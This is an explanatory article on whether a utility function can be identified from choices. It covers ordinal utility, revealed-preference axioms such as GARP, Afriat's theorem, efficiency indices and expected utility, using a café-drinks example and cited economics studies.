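# Whether a utility function can be identified from the choices of bounded or history-dependent agents

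## What it means to identify a utility function from choices

A utility function assigns a number to each option an agent might choose, with higher numbers for the options the agent prefers. An observer cannot see these numbers directly and usually has only a record of choices, such as a shopper's receipts, a subject's answers in a laboratory or a legislator's votes. To identify a utility function from choices is to infer the numbers from this record, or as much about them as the record determines. Economists have worked on this since the 1930s, mostly for an idealised agent who considers every option, compares them all correctly and takes the best one. Real agents make mistakes, overlook options, look only a little way ahead and are influenced by their past, which makes identification much harder.

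### Three drinks

Suppose a café sells tea, coffee and water. A *menu* is the set of options an agent can choose from on one occasion. The café sometimes runs out of one of them, so a customer may face the full set or any of the three pairs. A *choice function* is a rule that gives the agent's choice from each menu. One regular customer takes tea whenever it is available, and otherwise takes coffee over water. Her *preference* is the ranking behind those choices. It compares any two drinks and has no cycles.

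A utility function *rationalises* her choices if maximising it reproduces them, meaning that no drink on the menu ever has a higher number than the one she took. Tea 3, coffee 2, water 1 rationalises them, as do tea 100, coffee 2, water 1 and tea −1, coffee −5, water −6. Any three numbers in the same order will do. Economists call such a utility function *ordinal* because only the order of its numbers carries information, not the sizes of the gaps. Coffee 3, tea 2, water 1 fails because maximising it would mean choosing coffee from the full menu.

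So a utility function exists here, though it is far from unique. Its existence wasn't guaranteed. There are two possible choices from each of the three pairs and three from the full menu, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible choice functions. Only 6 of them, one for each way of ranking three drinks without ties, come from always taking the highest-ranked drink available. The other 18 include those of a customer who takes tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea, because tea would need a higher utility than itself.

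*Identified* means fixed by the data and the stated assumptions, either uniquely or up to a named class of harmless changes. The customer's ranking is identified uniquely, while her utility function is identified only up to changes that keep the order. Two models are *observationally equivalent* if they predict the same choices in every situation observed. A feature of a model is identifiable if it is the same in all observationally equivalent versions of the model (Dufour and Hsiao 2008, "Identification", in the New Palgrave economics dictionary). We can therefore identify that she ranks tea above water, but not that tea is worth three times as much to her as water, because the numbers 3, 2, 1 and the numbers 100, 2, 1 predict the same purchases but give different ratios.

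The words "in every situation observed" matter because what can be identified depends on which menus the observer sees. If the café never runs out of anything, the observer only sees her choose tea from the full menu. The ranking tea, coffee, water and the ranking tea, water, coffee are then observationally equivalent. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, would call her ranking *set identified*, because the data rule out four of the six possible rankings but leave two. Seeing her choose once when the café had no tea would show which of the two is hers, but more visits to a fully stocked café would not. The study of identification concerns what the observer would know with unlimited data of the kind at hand, which is why, as Lewbel puts it, it logically comes before estimation.

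Lewbel also argues that identification always requires a model, even in a clean experiment. Everything so far has relied on the model that the café customer always takes the drink she ranks highest and that her ranking doesn't change from day to day.

### Where the question came from

The early theory of consumer choice did not have this problem, because it treated utility as something real inside the consumer. According to Hands in *The Road to Rationalization*, William Stanley Jevons, Léon Walras and Carl Menger built demand theory in the 1870s on utility, which they conceived as a quantity of felt pleasure. This view drew heavy criticism, and in the 1930s and 1940s economists replaced it with ordinal utility, which keeps the consumer's ranking of options but drops the quantities and the link to pleasure.

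In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), Paul Samuelson wrote that even the most modern analysis "shows vestigial traces of the utility concept". Economists had already dropped several assumptions about utility, such as that it is measurable and that the utility of one good does not depend on the others. Samuelson thought they should go further. If nobody knows by introspection how utility behaves, he argued, nobody should claim to know the shape of indifference curves, the lines that join bundles a consumer likes equally well.

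Samuelson instead started from purchases and required the purchases themselves to be consistent, an approach that grew into the axioms known as WARP, SARP and GARP. Later that year he reported, in a passage that Wong quotes, that a theory built on this base "included all the elements of the previous analysis".

Although Samuelson's aim, taken at face value, was to do without the utility function, which is nearly the opposite of trying to find it, Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, concludes from Samuelson's work of 1936 to 1940 that he advocated ordinal utility from about the middle of 1938. Moscati therefore considers the popular image of a young behaviourist out to purge economics of the concept misleading. By 1950, economists had shown that the consistency approach and ordinal utility theory were equivalent, so later researchers could treat consistent purchases as evidence of a utility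 function and try to identify it. Hands finds that economists moved from pleasure to rankings to choices partly to bring the theory closer to observation, but never agreed on exactly what its observable content was.

### Fit, uniqueness and convergence

Given a set of choices, one can ask whether any utility function fits them, whether only one does, and whether an observer's estimates approach the agent's actual utility function as the observer sees more choices. The answers to these questions can differ greatly, though people often treat them as the same question.

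If the observer doesn't restrict the candidate utility functions, at least one will fit any set of choices. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019) point out in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* that complete indifference rationalises any behaviour. A customer who likes all three drinks equally may take any of them on any day, so the utility function that gives every drink a zero fits all 24 choice functions, including the circular ones. The observer cannot refute it, because the receipt records which drink she took but not whether she would have been just as happy with another. The count of 6 out of 24 depended on ruling out ties.

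Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2018) note in *Preference Identification* that decision theorists usually reserve "identified" for the relation between a preference and its utility function. In this sense, identification concerns how many utility functions represent the agent's *entire* ranking, so it presupposes an observer who already knows that ranking. If the options are sums of money or bundles of goods, the observer must know infinitely many comparisons. Real data sets are finite, and this is more than a practical problem.

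Chambers and his co-authors use an example that can be retold with money. An agent chooses between sums from zero to one dollar and always prefers more. An experimenter offers a series of pairs, none of which includes a sum of exactly zero, so after any finite number of pairs there is a smallest sum offered so far. Now take a utility function that equals 1 at zero dollars, falls to 0 at some point below that smallest sum, and then rises steadily to 1 at one dollar. It increases across every sum the agent has faced, so it rationalises every choice, yet it rates getting nothing as highly as getting the full dollar. However many pairs the experimenter adds, a function of this kind will still fit, with its low point moved closer to zero as smaller sums are offered.

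Yet an experimenter who had *all* the choices between non-zero sums, and assumed that the preference has no sudden jumps, could conclude that zero is the worst option. Infinite data therefore identify the preference, even though no finite amount reliably gets close to it. Chambers and colleagues prove in the 2018 paper that, whatever the agent's preference, an unlucky experimenter can keep choosing preferences that fit the data perfectly but approach indifference among all options.

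The solution is again to restrict the candidates. If the experimenter assumes that more money is better, functions with a dip are ruled out. For bundles of goods, the 2018 paper shows that if the agent's preference is continuous and always favours more of everything, and the offers eventually come close to every possible bundle, then *any* sequence of preferences that have those same properties and fit the choices so far converges to the true one. We can't make a similar assumption about tea, coffee and water, but with only three drinks and an agent who makes no mistakes, a few menus reveal the whole ranking, so no convergence result is needed.

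Even then, utility functions are harder to recover than rankings. An example from *Recovering utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) can be adapted to the café. Suppose an observer has the customer's ranking exactly right from the start, and on day *k* assigns a utility of 5 + 3/*k* to tea, 5 + 2/*k* to coffee and 5 + 1/*k* to water. Each day's numbers are in the correct order, but they converge to 5, 5, 5, which represents a customer who doesn't care what she drinks. *Recovering utility* also shows that utilities do converge along with preferences in the richer setting of choice among uncertain money payoffs, provided the observer sets the utility of the lowest payoff to 0 and that of the highest to 1.

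### Bounded and history-dependent agents

An agent is *bounded* when she may fail to choose the option she ranks highest because she makes errors, considers only part of the menu, or plans only a few steps ahead.

Errors alone don't necessarily prevent identification. In the statistical half of their 2019 paper, Chambers and colleagues assume only that, from any pair, the agent is more likely to choose the option she prefers than the other one. The observer considers a suitably restricted class of preferences and picks the one that the fewest choices contradict. This estimate converges to the true preference as the number of choices grows, even if the observer doesn't know how the error rate varies from pair to pair.

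An observer who assumes that the customer is more likely to choose what she prefers can infer the wrong ranking. Suppose she prefers tea to coffee, but the café lists tea at the bottom of the board and she notices it on only one visit in three. She then takes coffee on two visits out of three. The observer's estimate still converges, but it ranks coffee above tea, and more visits make the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

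An agent with *limited attention*, as *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) describes it, maximises a stable preference over the options she actually considers, but the observer does not know which options those were. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) warns more generally that naive applications of revealed preference may go wrong for bounded agents, because their choices no longer directly reflect their preferences. The same paper also describes a form of boundedness for which ordinary choice data are enough to work out what is better for the agent. So boundedness does not rule out identification, but the observer has to know what kind of boundedness it is.

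An agent is *history-dependent* when her present choice varies with her past choices or experiences. For example, a customer might choose coffee after a week of drinking coffee, but would have chosen tea after a week of drinking tea. She need not be bounded, since she may choose perfectly each morning by a ranking that changes over time. An observer who assumes that one fixed ranking explains a month of her receipts may find contradictions, which are at least a warning. But if the receipts happen to look consistent, the observer will mistake the effect of her earlier drinks for a lasting taste for coffee.

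### From utility to the drink on the counter

Several things can come between a customer's utility function and her purchase. If she chooses without error, her choices depend only on how her utilities rank the drinks, so they don't reveal the size of the gaps between those utilities. With *noise*, she sometimes takes a drink she ranks lower because she misspeaks or her mood shifts. In softmax, a standard formula for noisy choice, such slips become rarer as the gap in utility widens. *Attention* determines which drinks she compares. The *description of the options* can also affect her choice, for instance if coffee comes with the breakfast unless she asks for something else.

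She may also have *several objectives*, such as taste, price and a good night's sleep, and the purchase shows only how she settled the conflict between them that day. *The past* affects her choice through habit. *Planning* matters because an afternoon coffee makes it harder for her to sleep at midnight, which she may or may not take into account at four o'clock. This order is partly for convenience, since several of these happen at once in a real customer.

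Attention shows most clearly how much freedom the chain leaves. Suppose that over many visits to the fully stocked café, a customer takes tea 60% of the time, coffee 30% and water 10%. She may like tea best, but she could also rank water first and tea last, and notice only one drink on each visit: tea on 60% of visits, coffee on 30% and water on 10%. If she takes whichever drink she notices, the receipts are the same. This construction works for every menu and every ranking, so, as *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026) notes, attention alone can account for any choices, with preferences playing no part. To infer preferences from choices, observers have to assume restrictions on how attention behaves.

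The observer sees only which drink the person buys, not the steps that lead to the purchase. A change in attention, or in another of those steps, can therefore offset a change in the ranking and leave every purchase unchanged.

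## The consistency axioms and how they are tested

Only 6 of the 24 choice functions open to the café customer come from a ranking without ties. We can find those 6 by listing every ranking of the three drinks, but a shop with a thousand products has too many rankings to list. Economists instead look for an *axiom*, a condition on the choices that holds exactly when some ranking could have produced them.

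### Choices from menus

The simplest such condition, *contraction consistency*, requires that an option chosen from a menu still be chosen after other options are removed. If the customer takes tea from the full menu, she must also take tea when water is no longer on the menu. If she always takes exactly one option and the observer sees her choice from every menu, a ranking can explain her choices if and only if they meet this condition.

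Her choices from pairs rank the three drinks unless they form a circle, with tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea. In a circle, she passes over each drink for one of the others when offered only those two, so whichever drink she chooses from the full menu breaks contraction consistency. The same argument works for any three options in a larger set.

If the observer can also record ties, a second axiom is needed. Suppose the agent would accept either tea or coffee from one menu. If she would still accept coffee from a larger menu, she must also accept tea from it. Dean proves in *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization* that the two axioms together hold exactly when a utility function rationalises the choices.

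Observing choices from every menu is difficult, because ten options make more than a thousand menus and twenty make more than a million. When some menus are missing, a customer can choose in a circle without violating contraction consistency. Suppose the café is always out of one of its three drinks, though not always the same one, so the observer sees only pairs, and the customer chooses in the circle above. No observed pair contains another, so she violates neither axiom, as Dean points out in an equivalent example, yet no utility function fits her choices.

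The *congruence axiom*, which Marcel Richter published in 1966, fills this gap by covering chains of choices. An option *x* is directly revealed preferred to *y* if the agent chose *x* from a menu that contained *y*, and revealed preferred to *y* if a chain of such choices leads from *x* to *y*. Congruence requires that if *x* is revealed preferred to *y*, and the agent chooses *y* from a menu that also contains *x*, then *x* is among her choices from that menu too. The circular customer violates congruence because her choices lead from tea to coffee to water, but she chooses only water when offered both water and tea.

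Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2016), in *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, stress the generality of Richter's theorem, under which congruence is necessary and sufficient for a rationalising order to exist, whatever the options are and whichever menus the observer sees. For finitely many options, the order is easy to build. Options are tied if chains run between them in both directions. The remaining chains run one way only, so the groups of tied options can be ranked from best to worst, with either order allowed for two groups that no chain connects. Congruence ensures that every rejected option ranks below the one the agent chose.

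Any set of choices is consistent with an agent who is indifferent among all options. Richter's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the agent strictly prefers what she chose to every available option she rejected, which her choices alone cannot show. Data on purchases at known prices make it possible to avoid this assumption.

### Choices from budgets

A budget is a menu too, the set of all bundles of goods that a given sum will buy. Suppose that on occasion *t* the prices are pₜ and the customer buys the bundle xₜ, and write p·x for the cost of bundle x at prices p. Then xₜ is *directly revealed preferred* to xₛ if pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ, meaning that xₛ would have cost her no more than xₜ did. If xₛ would have cost less, the preference is strict, because she could have bought xₛ and a little more of something for the same money, which would be better than xₛ alone if more is better. A bundle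 is *indirectly* revealed preferred to another if a chain of direct preferences leads from the first to the second.

Three axioms use these definitions. *Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) credits the first to Samuelson (1938), the second to Hendrik Houthakker (1950) and the third to Hal Varian (1982).

- The weak axiom, WARP: if xₜ is directly revealed preferred to a different bundle xₛ, then xₛ is not directly revealed preferred to xₜ.
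- The strong axiom, SARP: if xₜ is revealed preferred to a different bundle xₛ, directly or indirectly, then xₛ is not directly revealed preferred to xₜ.
- The generalised axiom, GARP: if xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, directly or indirectly, then xₛ is not *strictly* directly revealed preferred to xₜ.

GARP differs from SARP in its treatment of ties. Someone who cares only about the number of cups might buy two teas one day and two coffees the next, when each drink costs 1 on both days. Her choices violate WARP and SARP because she could afford each bundle when she bought the other, but they satisfy GARP because the two bundles cost the same.

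WARP compares two purchases at a time, so it misses inconsistencies that only appear across three or more. Suppose the café changes its prices daily and the customer has 2 to spend.

| Day | Tea | Coffee | Water | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 1 | 3 | one tea |
| Tuesday | 3 | 2 | 1 | one coffee |
| Wednesday | 1 | 3 | 2 | one water |

A shopper buys tea on Monday when coffee costs less, coffee on Tuesday when water costs less, and water on Wednesday when tea costs less. Her purchases therefore rank tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea. No two days contradict each other. For instance, she couldn't afford Monday's tea on Tuesday. Her choices satisfy WARP, which compares only pairs of purchases, but violate SARP and GARP, which also rule out longer cycles. According to *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), data of this kind fit a preference that can compare any two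 bundles, but not one that is also transitive, and a utility function needs both. Crawford and Tian (2026) note in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that WARP is enough when there are only two goods, because ruling out reversals between two purchases then rules out longer cycles too.

### Afriat's theorem

A customer who maximises a utility function that increases with every good must satisfy GARP, since otherwise some bundle would need a higher utility than itself. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the converse, which is much less obvious. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, set the theorem out, the following are equivalent for any finite list of prices and purchases:

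1. The purchases satisfy GARP.
2. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each per purchase, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases *s* and *t*.
3. A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalises the purchases.

The number uₜ is a candidate for the utility of the bundle xₜ, and λₜ is a candidate for the utility of one more unit of money on occasion *t*. Under the inequality, if xₛ would have cost 3 more than xₜ at the prices of occasion *t*, its utility can exceed that of xₜ by at most 3λₜ. If xₛ would have cost less, its utility must be lower than that of xₜ.

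Given such numbers, the utility function is

U(x) = the smallest, over all *t*, of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ).

Each purchase gives one linear function, which rises as the bundle grows, and U is the lowest of these functions at every point. At a purchased bundle xₛ, the function for that purchase equals uₛ, and the inequalities keep all the others at or above uₛ, so U(xₛ) = uₛ. Any other bundle she could have afforded on that occasion costs no more than xₛ, so the same function is at most uₛ there. Since U never exceeds that function, no bundle she could have afforded has higher utility than the one she bought.

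For example, a customer who buys the bundle (2,1) at prices (1,2) and (1,2) at prices (2,1) spends 4 each time, when the other bundle would have cost 5. The numbers u₁ = u₂ = 0 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 satisfy the inequalities, and the formula gives U = min(a + 2b, 2a + b) − 4 for *a* units of the first good and *b* of the second. But u₂ = 1 or u₂ = −1 would also work. The test therefore establishes that some utility function fits her choices, but not which of the two bundles she likes better. The next section measures this gap.

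The theorem also shows that some properties of utility can't be tested with data like these. If the purchases fit any utility function for which there is always a better bundle close by, they also fit a concave one, so no finite set of purchases from ordinary budgets could show that a customer's utility isn't concave.

Checking GARP is quick. Crawford and De Rock describe a method of Varian's that lists the direct comparisons, uses a standard algorithm to find all the chains, and then looks for a strict comparison that closes one. Another method uses linear programming to search for numbers that satisfy Afriat's inequalities, which also yields a utility function, though only one of many. Banzhaf (2026), in *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program*, adapts this method to survey choices about restoring damaged ecosystems in the southern Appalachians, adding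 small error terms where choices conflict. The average household's estimated willingness to pay for one set of improvements is between $44 and $210. A conventional statistical model gives $49 but requires much stronger assumptions about the form of utility and the errors.

### Measuring a failure

If the two purchases are swapped, the customer buys (1,2) at prices (1,2) and (2,1) at prices (2,1), so she always buys more of whichever good is more expensive. Each time she spends 5, when the other bundle would have cost 4. Each bundle is therefore strictly revealed preferred to the other, which violates GARP. Afriat's inequalities also have no solution. They require u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂, which add up to 0 ≤ −λ₁ − λ₂, and this is impossible because both λs must be positive.

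GARP gives only a yes or a no, so one slip in a hundred purchases counts as a failure. Afriat's *efficiency index*, also called the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), grades failures by how much the budgets would have to shrink to remove them. For a number *e* between 0 and 1, xₜ counts as directly revealed preferred to xₛ only if pₜ·xₛ ≤ e × pₜ·xₜ, and the preference is strict if the inequality is strict. The index is the largest *e* at which no violation remains (more precisely, the upper limit of such values). In the example, both comparisons are strict when 4 < 5e, so the violation remains for any *e* above 0.8. At 0.8 the two bundles tie, which GARP allows, so the index is 0.8.

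*Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) lists several of the many alternatives. They can give very different numbers for the same two purchases.

| Index | What it measures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Afriat | one shrinking factor for all budgets | 0.8 |
| Varian | a separate factor for each budget, averaged | 0.9 |
| Houtman–Maks | largest share of purchases that satisfies GARP | 0.5 |
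| Money pump | share of spending that a trader could extract | 0.2 |
| Minimum cost | cost of the comparisons to be ignored, as a share of spending | 0.1 |

Varian's index is higher than Afriat's here because shrinking one of the two budgets to just under 0.8 breaks the cycle, so the other can stay at 1. Varian used the lowest factor instead of the average. The money pump value comes from a trader who buys each bundle when it costs 4 and sells it to the customer when she pays 5, making 2 on her total spending of 10. The Houtman–Maks index is the easiest to explain but hard to compute. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) classes the calculation as NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast on large data sets.

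### How consistent people are

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) ran the best-known large test in *Who Is (More) Rational?*. They recruited 1,182 adults from an online panel built to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, subjects saw a randomly drawn budget line on a graph and used a mouse to divide points between two accounts. The line's slope set how many points in one account they had to give up for a point in the other. A computer then picked one of the accounts with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, each subject received €0.25 a point for one randomly selected round.

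The average efficiency index was 0.881. In Choi and colleagues' online appendix, 22.8% of subjects have no violations of GARP and 45.2% score above 0.95, a threshold that Varian had suggested. Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 subjects who picked points at random on the same kind of lines. The simulated subjects averaged 0.659, and all of them violated GARP. So most people in the experiment were far from random.

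Consistency scores were lower on average among older people and those with less income or education. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics. Choi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that consistency in the experiment reflects a more general ability to make decisions.

A subject can score highly without choosing sensibly. Someone who puts every point in the blue account scores a perfect 1, since she maximises "points in blue". But the two accounts were equally likely to pay, so whenever blue was more expensive she could have had more points at the same odds by switching to red. To catch this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each subject's choices, with the accounts swapped, and tested the real and mirrored choices together, which lowered the average score to 0.733.

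A high score also does not mean that anyone was maximising anything. A shopper who always spends half her money on each of two goods, without considering what she likes, satisfies GARP because her rule happens to maximise the product of the two quantities.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, compared the same people's choices in two settings. They used 24 months of meat and vegetable purchases by 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China, and 22 choices that each customer made in an experiment much like the Dutch one. The average consistency scores were almost identical, at 0.946 in the supermarket and 0.941 in the experiment, but customers' scores in the two settings were uncorrelated. This makes it harder to treat the index as a measure of one general ability, although the Dutch link with wealth could still hold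 for the kind of choice the experiment presents.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether each person's score was better than chance by shuffling her own spending shares across her budgets 10,000 times. At the usual 5% level, about 77% of people did better than chance in the experiment, but only about 23% did in the supermarket. So although the average supermarket score of 0.946 was nearly perfect, most shoppers' scores were not distinguishable from chance.

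### When budgets rarely cross

Passing a consistency test is informative only if the budgets make a violation possible. Suppose prices stay the same while a customer's spending doubles from 5 to 10. She can still afford everything she could buy with 5, but with 5 she couldn't have bought any bundle that costs 10, so her choices can't contradict each other. A violation is possible only when budget lines cross, so that each budget includes some bundles that the other doesn't.

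Even when budget lines cross, there may be little room for a violation. In the failing example, the lines cross where she buys 5/3 of each good. She violates GARP only if her choice on each line falls in the third of that line that lies inside the other budget. Someone choosing points at random would do this on both lines with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and so would pass the test eight times out of nine.

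Economists call the share of all possible choices that pass a test its *area*, a measure proposed by Reinhard Selten. The closer the area is to 1, the less a pass means. Crawford and Tian prove that for a fixed number of purchases, GARP's area approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, provided that relative prices stay within bounds and keep varying. This is because any cycle must include a step at which prices, averaged over the goods, were higher than when the customer bought the next bundle in the cycle. She could have afforded that next bundle only if it was concentrated on the goods that were relatively cheap. Nearly all ways of dividing a budget among many goods spread the money too evenly for that.

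The effect is large in data sets of realistic size. In simulations based on the spread of prices in American grocery data, more than 90% of random choices pass with 10 purchases of 9 goods. More data help little, since with 50 purchases the share that passes still reaches 95% by 20 goods. Stronger assumptions help more. With 10 purchases of 24 goods, almost all random choices pass. But if the test also assumes that the goods fall into six groups of four, and that the customer's ranking within each group doesn't depend on what she buys outside it, at most 7% pass. Passing is then more informative, but the added assumption may be false.

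### The dispute over the indices

Many papers describe an efficiency index of 0.8 as a consumer "wasting" 20% of her income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste implies she could have had something for less, and it's unclear what that would be. It can't be utility in the ordinary sense, since no utility function fits her choices. It could be the bundles themselves, but the index doesn't always match what she could have saved on them. In the example above, buying each bundle on the other occasion would have cost 8 in total instead of 10, which happens to be a saving of exactly 20%. Echenique gives another case in which the index is also 0.8 but the same swap would save 35%.

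Echenique also doubts that the index ranks people correctly. In his example, two shoppers, Alice and Bob, each switch between the same two sets of tastes. Alice uses one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates. Alice seems much more consistent, but both score 0.8 at the prices he chooses. The index depends on how costly the worst cycle is to break, not on how often the shopper's choices form a cycle.

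Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend the index by restating what it measures. A shopper is cost-efficient if each bundle she buys is the cheapest way to reach the utility it gives her. An index of 0.8 means that, under some continuous, increasing utility function, she never overspent by more than about 20% for the utility she got. It also means that, under every continuous, increasing utility function, she overspent by at least about 20% at least once. Echenique accepts this wording, which appeared in an earlier version of Polisson and Quah's note, and recommends it to other researchers.

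The cost interpretation settles what the index means but doesn't answer the complaint about Alice and Bob. One possible reply is that an observer cannot see tastes change. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) prefers the cost interpretation for this reason, since that interpretation uses only prices and purchases. This seems a fair defence of using the index to measure cost, but not of the common practice of calling the person with the higher score more rational. The choice of index may matter less in practice than the argument suggests, since Chen and colleagues compared four indices and found an average correlation of about 0.81.

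Every index also lacks at least one of two desirable properties, as Lanier and Quah (2024) prove in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*. The first is *accuracy*, which means that the index gives a perfect score exactly when a continuous, increasing utility function fits the data. The second is *continuity*, which means that tiny changes in the data don't make the score jump.

Their proof uses two purchases. A customer buys (4,4) at prices (2,1) and (2,5) at prices (1,2), spending 12 each time. On the first occasion (2,5) would have cost only 9, and on the second (4,4) would have cost exactly 12, so the choices violate GARP. If the first purchase moves even slightly along its budget line, towards less of the first good and more of the second, it becomes unaffordable on the second occasion and GARP holds. An accurate index must therefore give a perfect score after any such shift, however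 small, but a worse score to the original choices, so it cannot be continuous.

Afriat's and Varian's indices are continuous, so they lack accuracy. Both give the original pair a perfect score even though no such utility function fits. The Houtman–Maks index is accurate but not continuous. Lanier and Quah don't think the inaccuracy is serious, because whenever the Afriat or Varian index is perfect, an arbitrarily small change to the bundles would make the data pass. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out the same flaw in Afriat's index. The flaw arises only when a bundle costs exactly as much as the one bought, and the paper shows that this has probability zero under suitable conditions.

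Lanier and Quah show that when the data violate GARP, an observer usually cannot recover a utility function by picking the one that fits best. A best-fitting continuous, increasing function never exists under Varian's measure and almost never under Afriat's, because for any candidate, another fits slightly better. They suggest looking instead for rankings on which well-fitting functions agree. One bundle is *robustly preferred* to another if, beyond some level of fit, every utility function that fits at least that well ranks it at least as high. This gives the observer a partial ranking of bundles, even for a customer whose choices no utility function can explain.

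## How much a perfectly consistent chooser reveals

Suppose the café customer considers every drink and always chooses by the same ranking, so she passes every consistency test. An observer still can't learn everything about her utility function, and what remains hidden depends on the kind of choices the observer sees.

### Sure things and lotteries

As the first section showed, choices among sure options identify utility only up to an *increasing transformation*, a change of numbers that keeps their order. Such a change doesn't affect predictions of which drink she will take, but it can change predictions of which gamble she will take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of two fifty-fifty gambles, one between prizes with utilities 2 and 4, the other between prizes with utilities 0 and 5. The average utilities are 3 and 2.5, which favours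 the first gamble. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four prizes in the same order but changes the averages to 3 and 5, which favours the second.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, turned this problem into a method of measurement. If the gaps between utilities determine which gambles an agent takes, then her gambles should reveal the gaps. A *lottery* gives each of several outcomes with a known probability. Suppose the café sells scratch cards that win either tea or water, and the customer likes tea best, then coffee, then water. Offered a sure coffee or a card with a 60% chance of tea, she takes the coffee. At 80% she takes the card, and at 70% she is indifferent. Set the utility of water at 0 and that of tea at 1. If she values a lottery at its *expected utility*, the average of its prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities, then

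u(coffee) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

If the observer had started with water at 5 and tea at 25, coffee would have been 0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 5 = 19. These numbers are the first ones multiplied by 20, plus 5. Any two utility functions whose expected values fit all her choices among lotteries differ only by a positive multiple and an added constant, so her utility is identified up to scale and origin. Coffee lies 70% of the way from water to tea on both scales, but tea has 1.43 times the utility of coffee on the first and 1.32 times on the second, so her choices don't determine that ratio.

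Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent chooses as if maximising expected utility whenever her preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms, so the observer need not assume that she calculates averages. The first two axioms require that she can compare any two lotteries and that she ranks them without cycles. *Continuity* guarantees a switching point like the one at 70%. *Independence* requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which of the two she prefers.

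Under independence, one measured indifference determines many other choices. Suppose a card gives coffee with probability 80% and water otherwise. She would be just as happy if the café replaced the coffee with a 70/30 card for tea or water, which would give her tea with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%. She must therefore prefer the original card to one that gives tea with probability 50% and water otherwise, although the observer has never seen her choose between such cards.

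The uniqueness holds only among utility functions that value a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. Cubing every lottery's expected utility would keep the lotteries in the same order, but the results would no longer be such averages. So the 0.7 doesn't show that she enjoys coffee 70% of the way from water to tea. She might enjoy it exactly halfway and make the same choices because she dislikes risk and coffee is the sure option. The observer also can't compare the utilities of two customers who both have coffee at 0.7. One may love tea while the other only dislikes it less than the other drinks, so their choices don't show who should get the last cup if the aim is to maximise their total utility.

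Even a very full record of choices made without risk cannot replace choices between lotteries. Suppose someone divides any sum of money equally between two days. If she adds up the two days' utilities, and each extra dollar in a day is worth less to her than the one before, equal division is best whatever the exact shape of her utility function. So an observer could know how she would divide every possible sum and still not know how strongly she would avoid a gamble.

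*Utility theory front to back* (Cox, Hobson and Obłój, 2012) proves a far more general version, in which the observer knows how fast a person would spend at every date and level of wealth. Infinitely many utility functions still fit, including some under which she minds a given risk less as her spending rises and some under which she minds it more. The observer can infer from her plan that the last dollar she spends is worth the same to her at every date, but not how that worth depends on her starting wealth. If she also chooses how much to put into a risky asset, the paper finds that the observer can infer her attitude to risk from her choices. Those choices must then also satisfy a consistency condition, and if they don't, no utility function fits them.

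### Why concavity comes free

The customer's choices at 60% and 80% place the utility of coffee between 0.6 and 0.8. Each further well-chosen card can halve that range, but nobody observes an exact indifference at 70%. Purchases from budgets narrow down a utility function much less. The shopper in the previous section who bought (2,1) once and (1,2) another time could not afford either bundle when she bought the other, so she might prefer either one.

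This freedom helps explain an implication of Afriat's theorem, that no finite set of purchases at fixed prices can show that a shopper's utility isn't *concave*. If a utility function is concave, a mixture of two bundles is worth at least the average of their utilities, weighted in the same proportions, so an agent who likes two bundles equally never thinks a mixture of them is worse.

Purchases can't refute concavity, partly because budget lines are straight. Suppose one customer hates variety, so her utility is the number of teas or the number of coffees, whichever is larger. Another cares only about the total number of cups, which is a concave utility function. If they can choose either two teas and two coffees or three teas, the first customer takes the three teas and the second takes the four cups. But anyone who can afford two of each drink can also afford four of the cheaper one, which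 both customers like at least as much. Both therefore spend all their money on the cheaper drink, and an observer who sees only their purchases can't tell them apart. Samuelson wrote in 1950 that such purchases can never reveal these tastes.

Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*, attribute the rest of the explanation to the utility numbers not being unique and the data being finite. In their example, a shopper buys (4,1) at prices (1,2), (2,2) at prices (2,2) and (2,1) at prices (2,1), and likes the bundles in that order. When she bought (2,2) for 8, she could have bought (3,1), halfway between her best and worst purchases, for the same amount, so (3,1) can't be better than (2,2). If her utility is concave, the utility of (3,1) is at least the average of the best and worst bundles' utilities, so the utility of (2,2) is too.

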